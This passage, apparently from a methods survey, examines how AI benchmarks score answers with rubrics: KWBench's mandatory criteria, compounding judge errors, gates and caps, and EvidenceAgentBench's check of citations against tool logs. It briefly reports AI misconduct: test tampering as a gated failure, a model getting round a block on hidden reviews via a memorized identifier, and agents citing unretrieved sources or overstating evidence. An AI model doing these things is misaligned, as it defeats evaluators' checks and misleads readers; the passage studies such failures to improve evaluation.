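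| No goal relies on colleagues' feedback or the manager's opinion | Includes ratings by colleagues | He argues that they conspired against him |

All 16 models that Maloo tested scored zero. They wrote ordinary plans, with goals such as finishing a feature or contributing constructively to code reviews. Maloo estimates that the same answers would have scored 40 to 60% without the mandatory rule.

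Most of these criteria support the rule well. If one goal depends on hostile colleagues, the engineer's lawyer can build a case on that goal alone, and four sound goals don't help much.

The criterion about acknowledging the lawsuit is weaker. The manager asked only for goals, and a model could write five excellent ones, usable as written, without mentioning the earlier case. That answer would score zero because it didn't show its reasoning. One good-to-have criterion also rewards an answer for stating that the plan's true purpose is to build a record and that nobody really expects the engineer to reform. An employment lawyer might well want that statement removed, since the engineer could use it to argue that the plan was a pretext.

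### Results as of April 2026

The best model passed all the mandatory criteria on 27.9% of tasks. The table shows the four leading models and the one in twelfth place.

| Model | Tasks passed | Average score, zeros included | Average score of passing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 27.9% | 22.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.1% | 17.7% | 84.1% |
| GLM-5 Turbo | 20.4% | 16.8% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.7% | 12.0% | 76.6% |
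| GPT-OSS 120B | 10.8% | 8.1% | 75.1% |

Maloo concludes from the last column that models differ in which problems they recognize, but hardly at all in how well they do the work afterwards. The formula exaggerates how similar their work is, because every passing answer starts with 0.40 and only the remaining 0.60 can vary. Excluding that 0.40, the passing answers of the top 12 models earned between 53% and 74% of the available points. The averages also cover different tasks, because each includes only the tasks that model passed. Still, on the 26 tasks that both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 passed, their averages were almost equal, at 0.816 and 0.819.

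Answers that scored zero under this rule still met about half of the non-mandatory criteria. Claude Opus 4.6 met about 60% of the good-to-have criteria on the 158 tasks where it scored zero, and GPT-5.4 met about 55%. A plain sum would have given many of these answers respectable scores, so the mandatory criteria measure something that the others miss.

Newer models would probably do better. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) uses an even stricter rule for 70 questions about professionals' spreadsheets. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion, and there are about 11 per question on average. In September 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led with 38.3%, 28 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

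### Can one flaw void an answer?

Maloo argues that professional expertise is "conjunctive", meaning that the parts of an answer are useful only together. A contract review that misses the liability clause leaves the client exposed, however thorough it is otherwise. A polished answer to the wrong question may do more harm than an obviously incomplete one, because readers trust it.

In an example from Garre and colleagues, a researcher wants the codes in a clinical database that identify patients who have not left home for over four weeks. GPT-6 Astra listed three correct codes, but the file contains eight. A weighted sum would give the answer some credit for accuracy, but a researcher who selected patients with only those three codes could miss many others and would have no reason to suspect it.

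Their rubrics also show a technical reason for strictness, which is that a blank answer would meet about a third of the 791 criteria. Many criteria forbid an error or apply only if the answer mentions a certain item, and a blank answer meets nearly all of these. Requiring every criterion removes this unearned credit, because each rubric has at least one criterion that demands some content.

The argument is less convincing when the reader can find and fix the flaw. In the loan question, zero seems right for a lender who would act on answer B's wrong conclusion, but not for an analyst who would correct the due date and keep the rest. Zero scores also don't distinguish a model that usually misses one mandatory criterion from one that usually misses all five.

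Maloo offers further evidence that the rule isn't too harsh across the board. Pass rates range from 0% on tasks about flawed incentive schemes to 75% on research and technical tasks, where a task appears to count as passed if any of the eight leading models passed it. A rule that was too harsh on every task would presumably lower all the rates. But the rule could still be too harsh on strategic tasks, where experienced people disagree most about what an answer must contain.

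### Who decides what is critical

For each task, at least three language models, from the Gemini, Claude and GPT families, drafted criteria from notes on the expert's reasoning and the expected mistakes. Maloo then chose among the drafts, so one person largely made the final choice of what could void an answer. Practitioners checked that the scenarios, their difficulty and the reasoning were realistic.

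Maloo argues in defence that people can agree a particular mistake is real without agreeing on the ideal answer. This works for criteria that name a mistake, but by Maloo's count only 28% of the 1,131 mandatory criteria explicitly test whether an answer avoids a trap. Many of the others require specific content. For example, when a short seller (an investor who profits if a share price falls) attacks a company in a public report, the answer must avoid the trap of a point-by-point rebuttal, but it must also propose an aggressive financial response, such as a share buyback. A company short of cash might have good reason not to do that.

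Another task is even more contestable. A chief executive has six months of money left and can either cut everyone's pay by 40% or dismiss some of the staff. Of the 50 employees, 42 have signed a petition for the pay cut. A mandatory criterion requires the answer to choose layoffs, because the best employees could find other jobs and would leave after a pay cut. An answer that recommends the pay cut therefore scores zero, however carefully it is argued. The argument for layoffs is strong, but a thoughtful executive could disagree, for example in a town with few other employers.

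Maloo set the difficulty by imagining answers of different quality. A competent and insightful answer should pass all five mandatory criteria, and a superficial one should fail one or two. Maloo acknowledges that no human professionals have taken the test, so nobody knows whether they would pass. If experienced managers passed only 40% of the tasks, the models' results would look very different. An easier check would be to give several practitioners the 15 criteria for a task, without showing which are mandatory, and ask which ones should void an answer if failed.

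### How judging errors multiply

Suppose an answer meets all five mandatory criteria, but the judge wrongly fails 5% of the criteria that answers meet, and its errors are independent. The answer passes only if the judge makes no mistake on any of the five, and the probability of that is

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

Nearly one in four correct answers would score zero. Under a plain average, the same errors would lower a perfect answer's mean score only from 1.00 to 0.95.

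If the judge wrongly fails a share *e* of met criteria, a correct answer passes all *k* critical criteria with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The table shows this probability for a few values. The last column corresponds to the average rubric in GDP.xlsx.

| Met criteria that the judge wrongly fails | 1 critical criterion | 3 | 5 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 94% | 90% | 80% |
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 77% | 57% |
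| 10% | 90% | 73% | 59% | 31% |

For 95% of correct answers to pass five critical criteria, the judge could wrongly fail only about 1% of them on each criterion. That is a high standard, given that HealthBench's physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, though KWBench's criteria may be clearer.

Assuming that the judge's errors are independent gives the worst plausible result. If the errors cluster, for instance because the judge completely misreads a few long answers, fewer correct answers fail. In the extreme case, where the judge wrongly fails either all five criteria or none, 95% of correct answers still pass.

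A judge can also wrongly pass a criterion that the answer fails. If this happens 5% of the time, an answer that fails one of five critical criteria gets through only 4% of the time, because the judge must also make no mistake on the other four. Adding critical criteria therefore rejects more bad answers, but also more good ones.

But wrong passes may be much more common than wrong failures. Under KWBench's instructions, the judge passes a criterion if the answer addresses its substance, even imperfectly. *MCJudgeBench* (2026), a test of judges on requests with several requirements, found that judges with high overall accuracy can still be poor at spotting requirements that an answer meets only partly or not at all. According to *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a pass mark applied to a judge's scores lets through more answers than the same pass mark applied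 to the correct labels.

Wrong passes have a large effect on the pass rate when most answers are bad. Suppose that 20 of 100 answers meet all five critical criteria and the other 80 each fail exactly one. If the judge wrongly fails 5% of met criteria and wrongly passes 20% of unmet ones, about 15 of the good answers and 13 of the bad ones pass. The reported pass rate would be about 28% instead of 20%, and nearly half the passes would be mistakes. KWBench's low pass rates are therefore not evidence that its judge is too strict.

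### Why pass rates and overlaps are hard to interpret

The models' own failures multiply too. If a model met each mandatory criterion 77.5% of the time, independently, it would pass all five on 28% of tasks, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6. Maloo writes that the best model "fails 72% of these tasks completely", but if each failing answer missed only one mandatory criterion, the model would still have met about 86% of them. (Real failures probably cluster, in which case the share is lower.)

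For the same reason, pass rates from benchmarks with different numbers of critical criteria are not comparable. Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) make this point about their own results in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*. Their tasks had about 15 checks each, and no agent passed every check on more than 14.3% of tasks. On APEX-Agents, a similar benchmark with about four checks per task, the best result was 24.0%.

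Random errors could also explain part of the low overlap KWBench found between the tasks two models passed. At least one of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 passed 82 tasks, but both passed only 26 of these (32%). Maloo infers that the models recognize different kinds of problem, and recommends sending tasks to several models. But even if two models gave correct answers on exactly the same tasks, a judge that wrongly failed 5% of met criteria would make them appear to share only 63% of their passes. Variation between runs of the same model would lower the overlap further. Judge errors of this size would not reduce the overlap to 32% by themselves, so some of the difference is probably real, but Maloo concedes that the data do not rule out noise. Comparing two runs of one model would help, since differences in expertise could not explain any disagreement between them.

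### One judge and the best of three runs

Gemini 3 Flash is both the judge and one of the 16 models tested. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific requests in which two of the three judges also compete, warns that such a panel "needs explicit handling" because its composition affects the scores. KWBench has no other judges to dilute the effect. Gemini 3 Flash ranked ninth, passing 13.5% of tasks, so any bias towards its own answers was not enough to make it win. It may still favour or penalise certain styles of answer, and one resulting error on a mandatory criterion is enough to reduce a task's score to zero.

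Maloo argues that narrow yes-or-no criteria leave little room for opinion, but agrees that the benchmark needs more judges and a measure of their agreement. *PPTBench* (2026), which tests whether models can rebuild images as editable slides, has such a check. Three people independently labelled 200 cases without seeing the judge's verdicts or the models' names, and the developers compared their pass-or-fail decisions with the judge's. All three passed the same 52 cases, but they listed exactly the same remaining faults in only nine of them. People who agree that an answer is acceptable may therefore still disagree about its smaller faults, which is an argument for reporting the pass-or-fail result separately from the detailed score.

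KWBench ran every model three times on the whole set of tasks and published the run with the highest total. Maloo says this shows what a model can do under favourable conditions. But a user normally gets one attempt and has no rubric for picking the best of three. The best and worst runs typically differed by 1 to 3 points, so the published scores are probably about 0.5 to 1.5 points above each model's average. This matters little for first place, but the average scores of the models ranked fourth to ninth are within 1.4 points of each other, and another set of runs could easily reorder them.

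The effect is much larger when a tester chooses the best run for each task separately. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark of 100 programming tasks and reports the average of five runs per task, which is 67.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. Counting only the model's best run on each task would have raised the score to 80.9%.

### Gates and caps in ExpertCrowd-SWE

The tasks in ExpertCrowd-SWE are requests to change a large body of existing code, written by engineers who know it well. Vrdoljak and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of critical criterion, gates and blockers. Let *s* be the weighted sum of all the criteria and κ a cap between 0 and 1. Then

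$$\text{score}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if any gate fails}\\ \min(s,\kappa) & \text{if all gates pass but a blocker fails}\\ s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Gates cover anything that no maintainer of the code would accept, such as tampering with the project's own tests to make them pass. They carry no weight, so an answer earns no points for passing them. *DeliverBench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage projects, likewise gives its "fatal gates" a weight of zero and checks them separately. Blockers cover essential properties of the change, but a change that lacks one can still have some value. If an answer fails a blocker, its score is capped, for example at 0.60.

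KWBench gives partial credit instead of a simple pass or fail because pass rates would hardly separate the four weakest models, which earned full marks on only 1.0 to 3.8% of their runs. With partial credit, Gemini 3.8 Flash is clearly ahead of this group at 40.0%. The other three score between 32.2% and 33.5% and are indistinguishable.

Gates and blockers had modest effects. Failed blockers lowered the scores of 7.8% of the 3,495 runs, and failed gates reduced the scores of 2.3% to zero. Claude Opus 5.5's average fell the most, by 3.7 points, because its answers scored higher before the penalties. The gates did not lower Gemini 3.8 Flash's average, since its eight runs that failed a gate would have scored zero anyway. The seven models would have ranked the same without either rule.

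In KWBench, by contrast, the mandatory criteria decide almost everything. Gates matter less in the programming benchmark, partly because only 14 of its 100 tasks have them, and these cover conditions that few engineers would dispute. The programming benchmark's verdicts are also more reliable. Ordinary programs check nearly all the criteria, and model judges account for less than 1% of the total weight. Before release, the author's own solution to each task had to score exactly 1 and the unchanged code exactly 0. For 35 tasks, the developers also confirmed that the grader accepts a different valid solution, which tests whether it wrongly fails good answers. KWBench could add a similar test by having experts write a few good answers per task and checking that they pass.

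### Where a cap has to lie

Answer B in the loan question fails the critical criterion and scores 0.58 on the others. A gate on that criterion lowers its score to 0. A cap of 0.60 has no effect, because B is already below it.

The critical conclusion is worth 5 of the 12 positive points, so an answer without it can earn at most 7/12, or 0.58. A cap has an effect only if it is lower than what the other criteria can earn, so a cap of 0.60 would matter only if the critical criterion were worth less than 40% of the points.

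A rubric author needs an even lower cap to rank every answer with the wrong conclusion below every answer with the right one. An answer that gives only the correct conclusion scores 5/12, or 0.42, so the cap must be below that. A cap of 0.40 would put B just below this minimal answer but well above a blank answer. If the minimal answer also triggered the −4 penalty, it would score only 0.08, and the cap would have to be below 0.08 to guarantee the order.

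### A rule for accepting consultants' reports

Asthana and colleagues set a standard for deciding whether a client could use an AI-written consulting report. Former consultants scored each report from 0 to 3 on each of five qualities, such as the accuracy of its data and the rigour of its analysis. Each report also had about 15 yes-or-no checks specific to its task. To be acceptable, a report must pass at least 80% of the checks, average at least 2.5 across the five qualities and have no zero on any of them.

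This is milder than KWBench's rule, because a report can fail any three of 15 checks and still pass. One of those three could be the check on the final recommendation. If the tester regards that check as critical, it needs a separate rule.

The ban on zeros resembles such a rule, but it has no effect because any report with a zero also misses the required average of 2.5. That average across five qualities requires 12.5 points, and a report with one zero can get at most 12. Asthana and colleagues noticed that all 57 reports with a zero also failed another condition, and they keep the ban as a safeguard against failures that their data do not yet contain. But no future report could fail on the ban alone unless they lower the required average to 2.4 or less.

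The three agents in the test produced acceptable reports on 12.9 to 15.7% of the 70 tasks, and the differences were not statistically significant. A continuous score from 0 to 100, based half on the checks and half on the five qualities, did separate them. The rule on zeros affects this score because any zero voids it. Claude Opus 4.6 had a zero on 29 of its 70 reports, and the rule lowered its average from 50.2 to 38.5. OpenAI's o3-deep-research had seven such reports, and its average fell from 61.5 to 61.4.

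### Seven points out of ten

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from OpenAI, uses a pass mark and no critical criteria. Scientists wrote research problems in physics, chemistry and biology, each with a 10-point rubric, and an answer that scores at least 7 counts as a success. At release, the best models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, succeeded 25% of the time, averaged over 30 attempts per problem. Like KWBench, the benchmark has no human results for comparison.

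A pass mark can make a criterion critical even if the rubric doesn't label it that way. If an answer needs 70% of the points to pass, it must meet every criterion worth more than 30%. In one physics rubric, each listed item is worth 1 or 1.5 points, so an answer can miss any two of them and still pass, even if one is the final result. Whether an answer can pass without meeting the most important criteria therefore depends entirely on the weights, including any that the author has put in the wrong order.

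Small judging errors matter most near the pass mark, since an answer with 6.5 points fails and one with 7 passes. The judge in FrontierScience returns only the total points, so a developer cannot tell from its reply which item caused an answer to fail. Averaging over 30 attempts reduces the effect of random errors, but does not correct a consistent tendency to be too generous or too strict.

The loan answers come out quite differently under these rules. The pass mark in the table is 70% of the positive points.

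| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with the penalty | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Zero for a wrong conclusion | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Cap of 0.60 for a wrong conclusion | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Cap of 0.40 for a wrong conclusion | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Pass mark, with the penalty | fail | fail | fail |
| Pass mark, without the penalty | fail | fail | pass |
| Every criterion required | fail | fail | fail |

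With a pass mark and no penalty, only answer C passes, and it treats a cancelled credit line as available money. A gate on the conclusion doesn't affect C either, because its conclusion is correct. To give C a zero, the rubric's author would also have to make the credit-line error critical, as KWBench does with predicted traps. Even then, an answer that avoided the error but cited files the model never opened would keep its full score.

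## EvidenceAgentBench and checking citations against what the model read

Answer C in the loan question cites files that the model never opened, and none of the rules so far deducts points for that. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) tests medical research agents with a rubric that penalizes such citations. A program applies the penalty by comparing the answer with the tool log.

The benchmark has 65 clinical questions from 50 systematic reviews that Cochrane, an international health research network, published between July and October 2026. A systematic review collects the studies on a question and weighs them together. Cochrane reviews also use a system named GRADE to rate the certainty of the combined evidence as high, moderate, low or very low (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024, *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*).

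One question is whether counselling, nicotine replacement and support after discharge help smokers in psychiatric hospitals quit. According to the review, patients who had this help were 1.81 times as likely to be abstinent after six months, but the certainty of the evidence is low. A good answer therefore reports the benefit but uses "may" to show the uncertainty.

The agent finds the studies itself by searching PubMed and Europe PMC, two databases of medical papers. It reads the abstracts it selects and must submit an answer within 40 messages. Gumus ran four open-weight models (models that anyone can download) as agents and a fifth, Gemma 4 31B, as the judge, all on one laptop.

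### One template for every question

A script fills in the same template for each question with the findings of its review.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Gives the direction of the effect as the review does | +3 |
| Gives the size of the effect with its confidence interval | +2 |
| States the certainty within one level of the review's | +2 |
| Words the effect to match the certainty, such as "may" for low | +1 |
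| Gives one of the review's reasons for lowering the certainty | +1 |
| Cites at least two relevant sources retrieved in the session | +2 |
| Reports the review's finding on harms | +1 |
| Cites a source that is fabricated or was never retrieved | −6 |
| Cites an irrelevant source as support | −4 |
| Overclaims, for example by presenting the effect as proven | −3 |
| Advises a specific patient or goes outside the question | −3 |
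| Explicitly refuses to answer | −2 |

The positive points available for a question range from 10 to 12 because some reviews give no reason for lowering the certainty or report no harms. An eighth positive criterion, for a caveat specific to the question, stays inactive until a physician confirms it. The score formula is HealthBench's, and any answer with a negative score gets zero.

Gumus made the penalties large on purpose. One fabricated citation deducts more points than an answer earns for getting both the direction and the size of the effect right. Because all the questions share a template, an error also carries nearly the same penalty on every question, which is not true of HealthBench.

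An answer needs a score of 0.60 to pass. The table shows what happens to an answer that is perfect except for the faults listed.

| Fault | 12 points available | 10 points available |
|---|---|---|
| A source never retrieved | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| An irrelevant source | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| An irrelevant source and wording that is too strong | 0.58 | 0.50 |

The penalty for citing an unretrieved source puts any answer below the pass mark, so it works as a critical criterion. An otherwise perfect answer that cites an irrelevant source barely passes, and it fails if it loses another point. The agents lost the wording point most often, so in practice an irrelevant source can easily decide whether an answer passes.

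The loan rubric also has 12 positive points. A −6 penalty for citing unopened files would lower answer C's score from 1.00 to 0.50. The −4 penalty for the cancelled credit line would lower it further to 0.17, well below A (0.67) and B (0.58).

### Why a program checks the citations

Every search result in EvidenceAgentBench begins with the identifiers of the papers it contains. The program collects these, extracts the identifiers cited in the answer, and applies the −6 penalty if the answer cites one that no tool returned. In a pilot, Gumus left this check to the judge, which applied the penalty to some answers that didn't warrant it and missed others that did.

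Other experiments suggest that models are poor at this task. *GhostCite* (2026) gave 13 models 100 references, half of them invalid, and let the models search online. Their average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of genuine references, and 76% of genuine papers from 2024 and 2025, most of which were too recent for it to know. Access to three databases didn't reduce the false alarms, because the model tended to flag a paper as soon as one database had no record of it. Newer models did much better, but EvidenceAgentBench depends on reviews published in the second half of 2026, and a judge working from memory might well think they were invented.

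The program has an easier task than these models had, because it only checks whether a paper's identifier is on a list that the tools produced a few minutes earlier, not whether the paper exists. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, a 2026 method, applies the same principle more widely. Its judge must check any criterion about what an agent did against the record of the agent's actions, and never rely on the agent's own account.

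Even so, the program needed several extra rules because agents put identifiers in bold type or ran them together with brackets, and some publishers use unusual formats. Gumus added each rule after the program made a mistake on a real transcript.

The penalty is also harsher than its description suggests. Ten answers cited an identifier that no tool had returned, but in eight of them the agent had mistyped one that a tool did return. Only one of the ten identifiers was neither similar to a retrieved one nor real. All ten answers failed, and nine would have passed without the penalty. The check is almost perfectly reproducible, but a −6 usually doesn't mean that the agent invented a source. Mistyped identifiers still matter, since two of them belonged to other real papers, but they hardly deserve the same deduction as invented sources.

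### Retrieved, read and relevant

A paper counts as retrieved if it appears in a list of search results, whether or not the agent read it. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) examined the logs of two agents that write research reports. The one based on GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19% of the documents it cited, and the one based on Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Both relied mostly on the short extracts that a search engine returns.

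In the loan question, a program that treated every name in the folder listing as retrieved would give answer C no penalty. To penalize C, it would have to look for the command that opens a file. EvidenceAgentBench records whether an agent fetched the review's abstract, but doesn't use this in the penalty.

A cited paper can also be real, retrieved and read but unrelated to the claim. Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, checked 4,863 citations by biomedical agents and found that only 0.7% did not lead to a paper. Of the rest, 15.9% led to a paper that did not support the claim, according to one judge model, or 10.6% according to another. One agent correctly reported that a vaccine was about 91% effective but cited the identifier of an eye study that never mentions vaccines.

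A program that compares identifiers cannot detect this, so Gumus leaves relevance to the judge. The judge receives the question, the answer, the criterion and the list of retrieved identifiers, but not the papers or their titles, so it must judge a source's relevance from what the answer says about it. Such verdicts may be unreliable. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a test of citation checking in which judge models without retrieval tools had a recall of only 16 to 17%.

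### The empty-answer test

Before grading any agents, Gumus sent the judge each criterion with an empty answer and an empty list of sources. An empty answer contains no correct statements or errors, so the judge should return "not met" every time. In the first run, it marked the refusal penalty as met on 14 of 30 questions, apparently because it treated the empty answer as a refusal.

Gumus reworded the penalty so that it applies only when the answer says it cannot or will not help, and added that an empty answer is not a refusal. The judge then returned "not met" for all 745 active criteria.

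The fault would not have changed the score of an empty answer, which is zero anyway. But a judge that treats an empty answer as a refusal may also take two points from an answer that merely leaves something out. It would also inflate the count of refusals, which Gumus reports separately for ten harmless questions on sensitive subjects such as emergency contraception. The new wording didn't completely solve the problem. None of the submitted answers was a refusal, but the judge still penalized nine runs in which the agent had run out of messages, because it treated the unfinished last line as an evasion.

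An empty answer can also get undeserved credit, as it would on about a third of the criteria in GDP.xlsx. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that people delegate to agents, includes a similar check, which runs an agent that sends one uninformative reply and uses no tools. That agent passed none of the 397 tasks.

Such tests take almost no effort, and every rubric author could run them. But they find only the faults that an empty answer can trigger. An empty answer cites nothing, so testing one could not reveal that the penalty for irrelevant sources was ambiguous.

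### Scores with the review findable and hidden

Gumus tested the agents under two conditions. In the Open condition, the agents could find the Cochrane review, and each answered every question three times. In the Clean-room condition, the tools excluded the review, the rest of the Cochrane database, and anything published after the review's literature search. Each agent answered 40 questions once under these restrictions.

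| Agent | Open score | Questions passed in all three Open runs | Clean-room score | Clean-room answers submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 0.895 | 83% | 0.432 | 27 of 40 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 0.888 | 89% | 0.570 | 39 of 40 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.876 | 80% | 0.434 | 31 of 40 |
| Ornith 1.5 | 0.839 | 71% | 0.320 | 20 of 40 |

Gumus ranks one agent above another only if their scores differ by at least 0.07 and the confidence interval of the difference excludes zero. By this rule, no Open difference was large enough.

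The Open score mostly measures whether an agent can find the latest review and report it correctly. The agents retrieved the review in 83 to 87% of runs, but only about 4 to 6% of the papers it cites. Finding and reporting the latest review is a useful skill, since a doctor would also want that review, but it is different from weighing the original studies.

The agents most often lost the point for wording, which they missed in 19 to 33% of Open runs. They usually named an acceptable level of certainty but then stated the effect too strongly, for example by saying that a treatment "makes little or no difference" when the certainty was low. Gumus leaves it to physicians to decide whether that phrase deserves the deduction. When the agents had read the review, 18% of their answers overstated its finding. A citation check would miss these overstatements because the source is real, relevant and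 in the tool log.

Singha Roy and colleagues found the same tendency in longer research reports. To correct it, they gave the agents the full text of their sources and told them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. With both changes, the share of main claims that were materially too strong fell from 29% to 12% for the Luna agent and from 61% to 25% for the Sonnet agent, while either change alone helped much less.

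The idea of hiding the review comes from *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026), which hid reviews for a much larger set of Cochrane questions. With the reviews hidden, measured factual quality fell by 0.020 to 0.172 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the system. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, got around the block at first by requesting the review from Europe PMC under an identifier it had memorized.

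The drop in EvidenceAgentBench was larger, partly for reasons that have little to do with medicine. In 43 of the 160 Clean-room runs, the agent never submitted an answer, usually because it kept rewording its searches until it ran out of messages. Gumus repeated 24 questions with a limit of 80 messages for the three agents that had this problem most often. Muse Glimmer's average on them rose from 0.275 to 0.569, about the same as Nemotron had scored with a limit of 40. Much of Nemotron's lead in the table therefore probably comes from submitting an answer before running out of messages.

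The rubric also covers things that an agent may be unable to work out without the review, such as the review's combined estimate. Of 17 failed Clean-room answers that an AI assistant classified for Gumus, 10 gave a lower certainty than the review but faithfully reported the evidence the agent was allowed to see. A low score for such an answer is weak evidence that the agent made a mistake.

### Failures among answers that had read the review

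In the Open condition, 51 of the 769 submitted answers failed. The failure rate was 29.8% when the agent never retrieved the review and 2.3% (15 of 639 answers) when it read the review.

All 15 failed runs had a citation penalty and would have passed without it, so none failed because of what it said about the treatment. Only eight Open runs received the −6 penalty for citing a source that wasn't retrieved, so at least seven of the 15 failures must involve the −4 penalty for citing an irrelevant one.

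This result depends on verdicts that another judge might not repeat. If the penalty were reliable, the result would be reassuring, because it would mean that agents that read the review almost never fail except by citing badly.

### What changed with a second judge

Gumus had a second judge model, Laguna S 2.1, regrade all 117 submitted Clean-room answers and 52 Open answers set aside for physicians to grade later. The two judges agreed on 89.8% of the 1,772 verdicts, with a kappa of 0.79, which looks like good agreement.

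Most of the exceptions would have had little effect on the scores, but the judges differed widely on the irrelevant-source penalty. The second judge applied it in 43% of the answers and the first judge in 1%. Without this criterion, overall agreement rises to 0.932.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of the disagreement over this penalty. The judges disagreed on 180 verdicts, and on about 109 when the penalty is left out, so about 71 disagreements concern the penalty. That is 39% of the disagreements from less than 10% of the verdicts. On the penalty alone, the judges agreed about 58% of the time, and kappa is close to zero.

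The table shows how many of the six possible pairs of agents Gumus's rule could rank.

| Condition | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 0 | 3 |
| Open, without the penalty | 0 | 0 |
| Clean-room | 4 | 2 |
| Clean-room, without the penalty | 4 | 5 |

With the first judge, Muse Glimmer led Qwen3.8 by 0.019 on the Open questions, which is too little to rank them. With the second judge, it led by 0.085 on the same answers. Someone choosing between the two agents would get different advice depending on which judge Gumus used.

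One criterion can do this because of its weight. The agreement rate counts every verdict equally, but in the score this penalty counts four times as much as the point for wording. Each time it is applied, the penalty removes at least a third of the available points, unless the score reaches zero first. Reporting only overall agreement would hide the problem, so agreement on each heavily weighted criterion is worth reporting separately.

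Other findings hardly depended on the judge. The first judge withheld the point for wording in 26.3% of the submitted Open answers and the second in 27.7%.

### Useful strictness or an unclear criterion?

The second judge may have been right and the first too lenient. Jeong found that citations to the wrong paper are common in biomedicine, and a reader who sees a working link may trust it without checking. A medical benchmark should arguably deduct points whenever a source doesn't support the answer, even if half the answers lose points.

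But the second judge doesn't seem to have been harsher in general. Outside this penalty, it marked roughly 60 criteria as met that the first judge had marked as not met, and 49 as not met that the first had marked as met. A third judge, Ripple Preview, applied the penalty to 5% of the answers. Most likely, the judges interpreted this criterion differently.

The rubric deducts four points from an answer that cites a source "that is not relevant to the question" as if it supported the answer. Suppose an agent finds no good trial of smokers in psychiatric hospitals and cites one of psychiatric outpatients instead. In the GRADE system, this is indirect evidence. *Core GRADE 5* (2025), an article in a series on how to apply GRADE, says that reviewers may lower the certainty of evidence when a study's patients or treatments differ substantially from those in the question, but they needn't discard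 the study. A careful author would cite the outpatient trial and point out the difference, but it's unclear from the rubric whether that deserves the deduction.

Judges sometimes applied the penalty for this kind of care. The first judge applied it to 29 submitted answers across both conditions, and in 18 of these it noted in its explanation that the answer had described the source as indirect or as background. Among the transcripts that the AI assistant classified, 5 of the 28 answers that disclosed an indirect source received the penalty, and none of the 31 others did. These numbers are small, and a second AI coder often disagreed about which sources were indirect. But the effect is plausible because the judge doesn't see the papers, so an honest remark in the answer may be its only sign that a source doesn't quite fit. An answer that cited the outpatient trial without comment would probably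 avoid the penalty.

If so, the penalty has a perverse effect, because a developer could raise an agent's score by removing its caveats.

The judge's instructions included the line "Be strict: partial or implied coverage is NOT met," which may have added to the confusion. For a positive criterion, this means giving fewer points. For a penalty, it literally means deducting fewer points, but a judge could also take "be strict" as a reason to deduct more. Gumus did not test whether this wording contributed.

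A single judge would probably never have revealed the problem. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that when a rubric's terms are ambiguous, a judge model must choose one interpretation. If it chooses the same one every time, repeated runs will agree almost perfectly and the criterion will look clear. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* partly addresses this by telling the judge to report any criterion that is ambiguous or impossible to verify instead of awarding it.

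The evidence suggests that the criterion is unclear more than that it is usefully strict. A better version would have one penalty for citing a source on another subject and a separate one for presenting an indirect source as direct, with no deduction if the answer discloses the difference. The judge would also need the abstracts, which the agent's tools already retrieve. Judges might still disagree after these changes, but they would be answering the same question with adequate evidence.

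### What physicians can settle

Physicians are already reviewing the rubrics, and Gumus plans a separate study in which they will grade answers. In the review, they can keep, edit or delete each criterion, and so decide whether an answer should lose points for a disclosed indirect source. That decision depends on the rubric's purpose, so it can't be made by counting how many judges prefer each interpretation.

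In the grading study, physicians will apply the revised criteria to the 52 Open answers that Gumus set aside, without knowing which agent wrote an answer or how the judges graded it. Both judges will regrade the same answers with the revised criteria. The results will show whether either judge applies the irrelevant-source penalty as the physicians do and, if several physicians take part, whether the physicians agree with each other. If the physicians disagree, the criterion will still be unclear, and choosing a better judge won't help.

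The choice of judge may not depend much on this penalty, though. Gumus will adopt whichever of the two has the higher macro-F1 over all the verdicts, and only about a tenth of those are for the penalty. A judge could have the higher overall score because of the other criteria and still misapply the penalty, which is the criterion that changed the rankings. It would be safer to choose the judge for this penalty separately, or to leave the penalty out of the rankings until a judge applies it reliably.

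The study may also miss citation errors, because the physicians, like the judges, will see only the answer and a list of identifiers, not the papers. A physician and a judge may agree that a source looks relevant and both be wrong. Measuring how often this happens would require opening the cited papers and comparing them with the claims.

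## BigLaw Bench, TwinLab-Bench and credit for evidence

EvidenceAgentBench subtracts points from an answer that cites a source no tool returned. Other benchmark builders report grounding separately from the main score or require it for an answer to pass. A correct answer without support may therefore get full marks or fail, depending on the rubric.

### Two scores for one legal answer

Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms, released BigLaw Bench, a set of legal tasks, in August 2024. According to Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024), its lawyers based the tasks on time entries, the records lawyers keep of the work they bill. Each answer gets two scores.

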